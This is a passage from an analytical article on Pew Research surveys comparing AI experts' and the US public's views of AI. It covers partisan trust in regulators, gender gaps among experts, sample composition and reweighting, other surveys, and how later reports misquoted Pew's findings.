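| Group | Government, 2024 (%) | Government, 2026 (%) | Companies, 2024 (%) | Companies, 2026 (%) |
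| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 62 | 67 | 59 | 59 |
| Democrats | 54 | 74 | 59 | 65 |
| Republicans | 70 | 61 | 60 | 53 |

Democrats became more likely than Republicans to distrust the government to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. Distrust rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by nine among Republicans, which suggests that people were judging whoever was in power as well as the government's general ability to regulate a new technology. Because the change was larger among Democrats, distrust rose by five points overall.

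Overall opinion about companies stayed at 59% because the two parties moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. They had agreed in 2024 but were 12 points apart by 2026. One reason may be that some of the largest AI companies had worked closely with the Trump administration by then, though Pew did not ask people to explain their answers.

In the February 2026 survey, 63% of the public also said AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Pew asked these questions four months before 12 June, when the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The answers therefore cannot show whether the suspension changed anyone's confidence in the government.

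## Whose perspectives shape AI, and whom do the surveyed experts represent?

The AI experts Pew surveyed in 2024 also disagreed among themselves, and the largest divide was between men and women. McClain and colleagues found that male experts were far more optimistic than female experts. Men in the public were also more optimistic than women, but by fewer percentage points.

| Answer | Male experts (%) | Female experts (%) | Men, public (%) | Women, public (%) |
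| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US | 63 | 36 | 22 | 12 |
| More excited than concerned | 53 | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them | 81 | 64 | 31 | 18 |
| Will one day trust AI with important decisions | 58 | 30 | 18 | 9 |

Female experts were also more likely to want more control over AI in their own lives (67%, compared with 54% of male experts).

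Chance can't explain a gap as large as the 27 points on AI's effect on the country. With about 750 men and 213 women, the margin of error for the difference between them is:

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 750 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 213) ≈ 0.073, or about 7 points

The gap is nearly four times that. Still, only 23% of female experts expected a negative effect, compared with 12% of men. Another 36% expected an equal mix of good and bad, compared with 19% of men.

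Pew describes the gender gaps as more pronounced among the experts. They usually are in percentage points, but fewer of the public were positive about AI, which limited how large their gaps could be. Only 22% of men in the public were positive about AI's effect on the country, so women could not have trailed them by 27 points, as they did among the experts. On this question, men in both groups were about 1.8 times as likely as women to be positive. On medical care, where more of the public was hopeful, the gap was 20 points among the public (54% of men and 34% of women) and 17 points among the experts (89% and 72%).

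The gender gap among experts may partly reflect differences in the work men and women do. The conferences where Pew found its experts ranged from technical meetings to those on fairness and ethics, and people who study AI's harms may well be more cautious about it. Female experts were much more worried than male experts about bias, misuse of personal data and inaccurate information, but about equally worried about impersonation and job loss. That pattern would fit a difference in fields, but readers can't check this from the report because Pew did not publish results by field.

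### Whose views do AI designers take into account?

Pew also asked how well the people who design AI programs take into account the experiences and views of six groups. The table shows the share who answered "very well" or "somewhat well", and the share of the public who were unsure.

| Group | Experts, 2024 (%) | Public, 2024 (%) | Public, 2021 (%) | Public unsure, 2024 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
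| Men | 75 | 42 | 51 | 37 |
| White adults | 73 | 40 | 48 | 39 |
| Asian adults | 50 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Women | 44 | 27 | 36 | 38 |
| Black adults | 27 | 19 | 25 | 42 |
| Hispanic adults | 25 | 17 | 23 | 44 |

For every group, a larger share of experts than of the public thought AI designers took its views into account well, partly because fewer experts were unsure (between 15% and 21%). Among people who gave a view, about a third of both experts and the public thought designers did this well for Black adults, and the result for Hispanic adults was similar. For men and for White adults, the shares were about 90% of experts and two-thirds of the public, so experts saw a wider difference than the public did in how designers treat these groups.

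Female experts saw the widest difference. While 86% of them thought designers took men's views into account well, only 27% thought so about women's views. Among male experts, the figures were 73% and 50%. Women in the public were also less positive than men about how well designers considered women's views (22% compared with 33%).

Not every group was more critical than others of how well AI designers considered its views. Among Hispanic adults, 23% thought designers considered Hispanic views well, compared with 15% of White adults. Black and White adults gave nearly the same answer about Black adults' views (16% and 17%).

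The public's ratings fell by six to nine points for all six groups from 2021 to 2024, while the share who were unsure hardly changed. The rating for men fell as much as the rating for women, and the rating for White adults fell at least as much as those for Asian, Black and Hispanic adults. People may therefore have simply come to think less of those who make AI, as they do not seem to have decided that designers had begun to favour men or White adults. Concern about AI in general rose over the same period.

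These answers measure perceptions of AI designers, not bias in AI systems. To measure bias, researchers have to test a system, for example by giving a lending program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's race.

In one interview, a Black expert described asking an AI program for a picture of a Black family at a table and getting images in which everyone was biracial. In another, a White expert attributed bias to training data scraped from the internet, which comes mostly from wealthy Western countries, and called the bias "completely unintentional". If the second expert is right, a designer who cares about every group could still build a biased system.

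### Who were the surveyed experts?

About 79% of the 1,013 experts were under 45, 66% worked at a college or university and 40% were students. Another 21% worked at a private company, 4% at a nonprofit and 2% in government. Two-thirds had worked on or studied AI for less than ten years.

Men made up 74% of the expert sample and women 21%. Half of the experts were Asian, 32% were White, 5% (about 50 people) were Hispanic and 2% (about 20 people) were Black. Pew published no separate figures for Hispanic or Black experts. Even in a random sample, a result from 20 people would have a margin of error of about 22 points.

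In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence*, a Q&A about the study, Brian Kennedy explained that women and Black and Hispanic workers hold a smaller share of computing jobs than of US jobs overall. In their search for experts, the researchers therefore included meetings that groups such as Black in AI and Women in ML (machine learning) held alongside the NeurIPS conference.

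McClain and colleagues attribute the small number of Black and Hispanic respondents to the make-up of the field. But they warn that they did not design the study to estimate the demographics of people who work in AI, and that the choice of conferences and nonresponse may have affected the mix of respondents. The 2% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of AI experts who are Black.

### Would a different mix of experts change the results?

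Since men outnumbered women by more than three to one, the overall figures lie close to the men's answers. If men and women counted equally, the figure for AI's effect on the country would be (63 + 36) ÷ 2, or about 50%, instead of 56%. The next table makes the same adjustment for other questions.

| Answer | Experts as reported (%) | Equal mix of men and women (%) | Public (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
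| AI will have a positive effect on the US | 56 | 50 | 17 |
| More excited than concerned | 47 | 42 | 11 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them | 76 | 73 | 24 |
| Will one day trust AI with important decisions | 51 | 44 | 13 |
| Want more control over AI in their lives | 57 | 61 | 55 |
| Designers take women's views into account well | 44 | 39 | 27 |

The experts remain much more optimistic than the public. Even if every expert had been a woman, 36% would have expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, twice the share of the public and three times the share of women in the public. But the bare majority of experts who expected to trust AI with important decisions becomes a minority.

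The finding that experts and the public distrust companies to a similar degree also depends partly on how many academics replied. Little or no confidence in companies was more common among university experts (60%) than company experts (39%). Pew reported 55% for all experts, four points below the public's 59%. Counting the two groups of experts equally would lower the experts' figure to about 50%, or about nine points below the public's. It would also slightly raise the share of experts who are optimistic about AI's effect on the country, to 59%, because company experts were more positive than academics.

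An equal mix of men and women is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true proportions. Reweighting also cannot correct for differences between the experts who replied and those who didn't, because it only gives more weight to the women who replied. Suppose that experts who expected AI to be good for the country were twice as likely to reply as other experts of the same sex. The true positive shares would then be about 46% for men and 22% for women, or 34% in an equal mix, but reweighting the actual replies would still give 50%. The twofold difference is hypothetical, but the replies alone cannot rule it out.

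Another kind of selection happens before anyone sends out a survey. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the results on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours and noted that the experts were judging a field that employs them. When the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people who expected harm might not go into AI, she added that they might not have stayed. Such selection would make AI experts as a group less likely to expect harm, and this would show up even in a survey that every one of them answered.

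### Do other surveys find the same gap?

A smaller and mostly European survey also found practitioners more positive than the public, although its practitioners were much more negative about AI than Pew's experts. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 76 academics and industry professionals working on AI and 212 members of the public. Of these, 46% of the practitioners and 83% of the public thought AI's present effect on society was negative. For its future effect, the figures were 51% and 77%.

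In Pew's survey, only 15% of experts expected a negative effect on the country. The surveys differ in place, year and wording, and unlike Pew, Loakman and Lin did not label the middle of their five-point scale "equally positive and negative". They recruited people through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a site where people exchange survey answers. Neither of their groups is a random sample, and 30% of their public group worked in technology outside AI. Their results support the direction of the gap between experts and the public but are weak evidence of its size. They also suggest that expert optimism depends heavily on which experts answer.

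Loakman and Lin also asked about training AI on copyrighted work without the owner's consent, which Pew did not cover. Most people in both groups opposed it, but 31% of practitioners favoured it, compared with 4% of the public.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, also describes an Elon University comparison of experts and US adults. Elon asked both groups how AI would affect human abilities by 2035. For decision-making and problem-solving, 48% of US adults and 30% of experts expected more harm than good.

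The other comparison, by the Forecasting Research Institute, was about the speed of change. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. (The summary at the front of the Stanford chapter gives the experts' figure as 80%, which does not match the chapter's text.) Where the two groups' forecasts about AI's abilities differed, the public usually expected slower progress. Experts can therefore expect bigger changes from AI than the public does, or better ones, and a survey about one expectation does not measure the other.

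Pew does not appear to have surveyed AI experts again. The method note to *Americans and AI 2026* describes only a survey of 5,119 US adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). Any comparison of the public's 2026 answers with those of Pew's experts uses expert answers from autumn 2024.

### How have others used the report?

Pew prints a warning under its charts that the expert results represent only the experts who responded. People who quote the results often leave out this warning.

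Stanford HAI's AI Index relies on Pew for much of its chapter on public opinion. It quotes Pew's figures for experts and the public on how AI will affect the economy, schools, medical care and the way people do their jobs, and on whether it will lead to fewer jobs. The chapter gives the correct year and defines the experts as Pew does, but its description of the survey omits the warning.

One of the chapter's highlights also overstates Pew's results by claiming that experts and the public "disagree on nearly everything about AI's future", apart from harm to elections and personal relationships. Pew found that the two groups had similar views on regulation, bias and inaccurate information, and the chapter notes their agreement about cashiers, journalists and software engineers. The same highlight describes the 50-point gap over how people do their jobs as a gap "on jobs alone", which a reader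 could easily take to mean the number of jobs, where the gap was 25 points.

The claim then spread to the news in April, when The Next Web reported in *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) that expert opinion and public sentiment "point in opposite directions" on nearly every dimension. Pew's figures don't support that, and a single expert survey cannot show that a gap is widening. The site was more careful in its later coverage of Pew's June 2026 report (The Next Web, 2026). It quoted the 56% of experts and 17% of the public who expected a positive effect on the country and dated the figures to 2024, but left out the warning beside them.

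Even Pew's own staff do not always mention that the expert results describe only the experts who replied. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Yam and Wiblin discussed the gaps between "experts" and the public on productivity, jobs, the economy and personal benefit without that qualification.

Loakman and Lin cite the report for its general finding that experts are more optimistic than the public. They describe the experts as authors of AI publications, although Pew also included conference speakers. In a footnote, they call the survey "American-centric" and argue that using members of a questionnaire panel caused "a substantial response bias".

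The first criticism is correct, but Pew chose experts living in the US to make them easier to compare with the US public, as Kennedy had already explained in the 2025 Q&A. The second criticism applies only to the public half of the study, because Pew did not recruit the experts from its panel. Panel members may well differ from people who refuse to join, but Pew invites them at random and weights their answers, while Loakman and Lin relied on volunteers and did neither.

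The 12% response rate among the experts is a more serious weakness, and their footnote does not mention it. Kennedy came closer to addressing it in the Q&A, when he acknowledged that Pew could not be certain its sample properly represented every part of the field.
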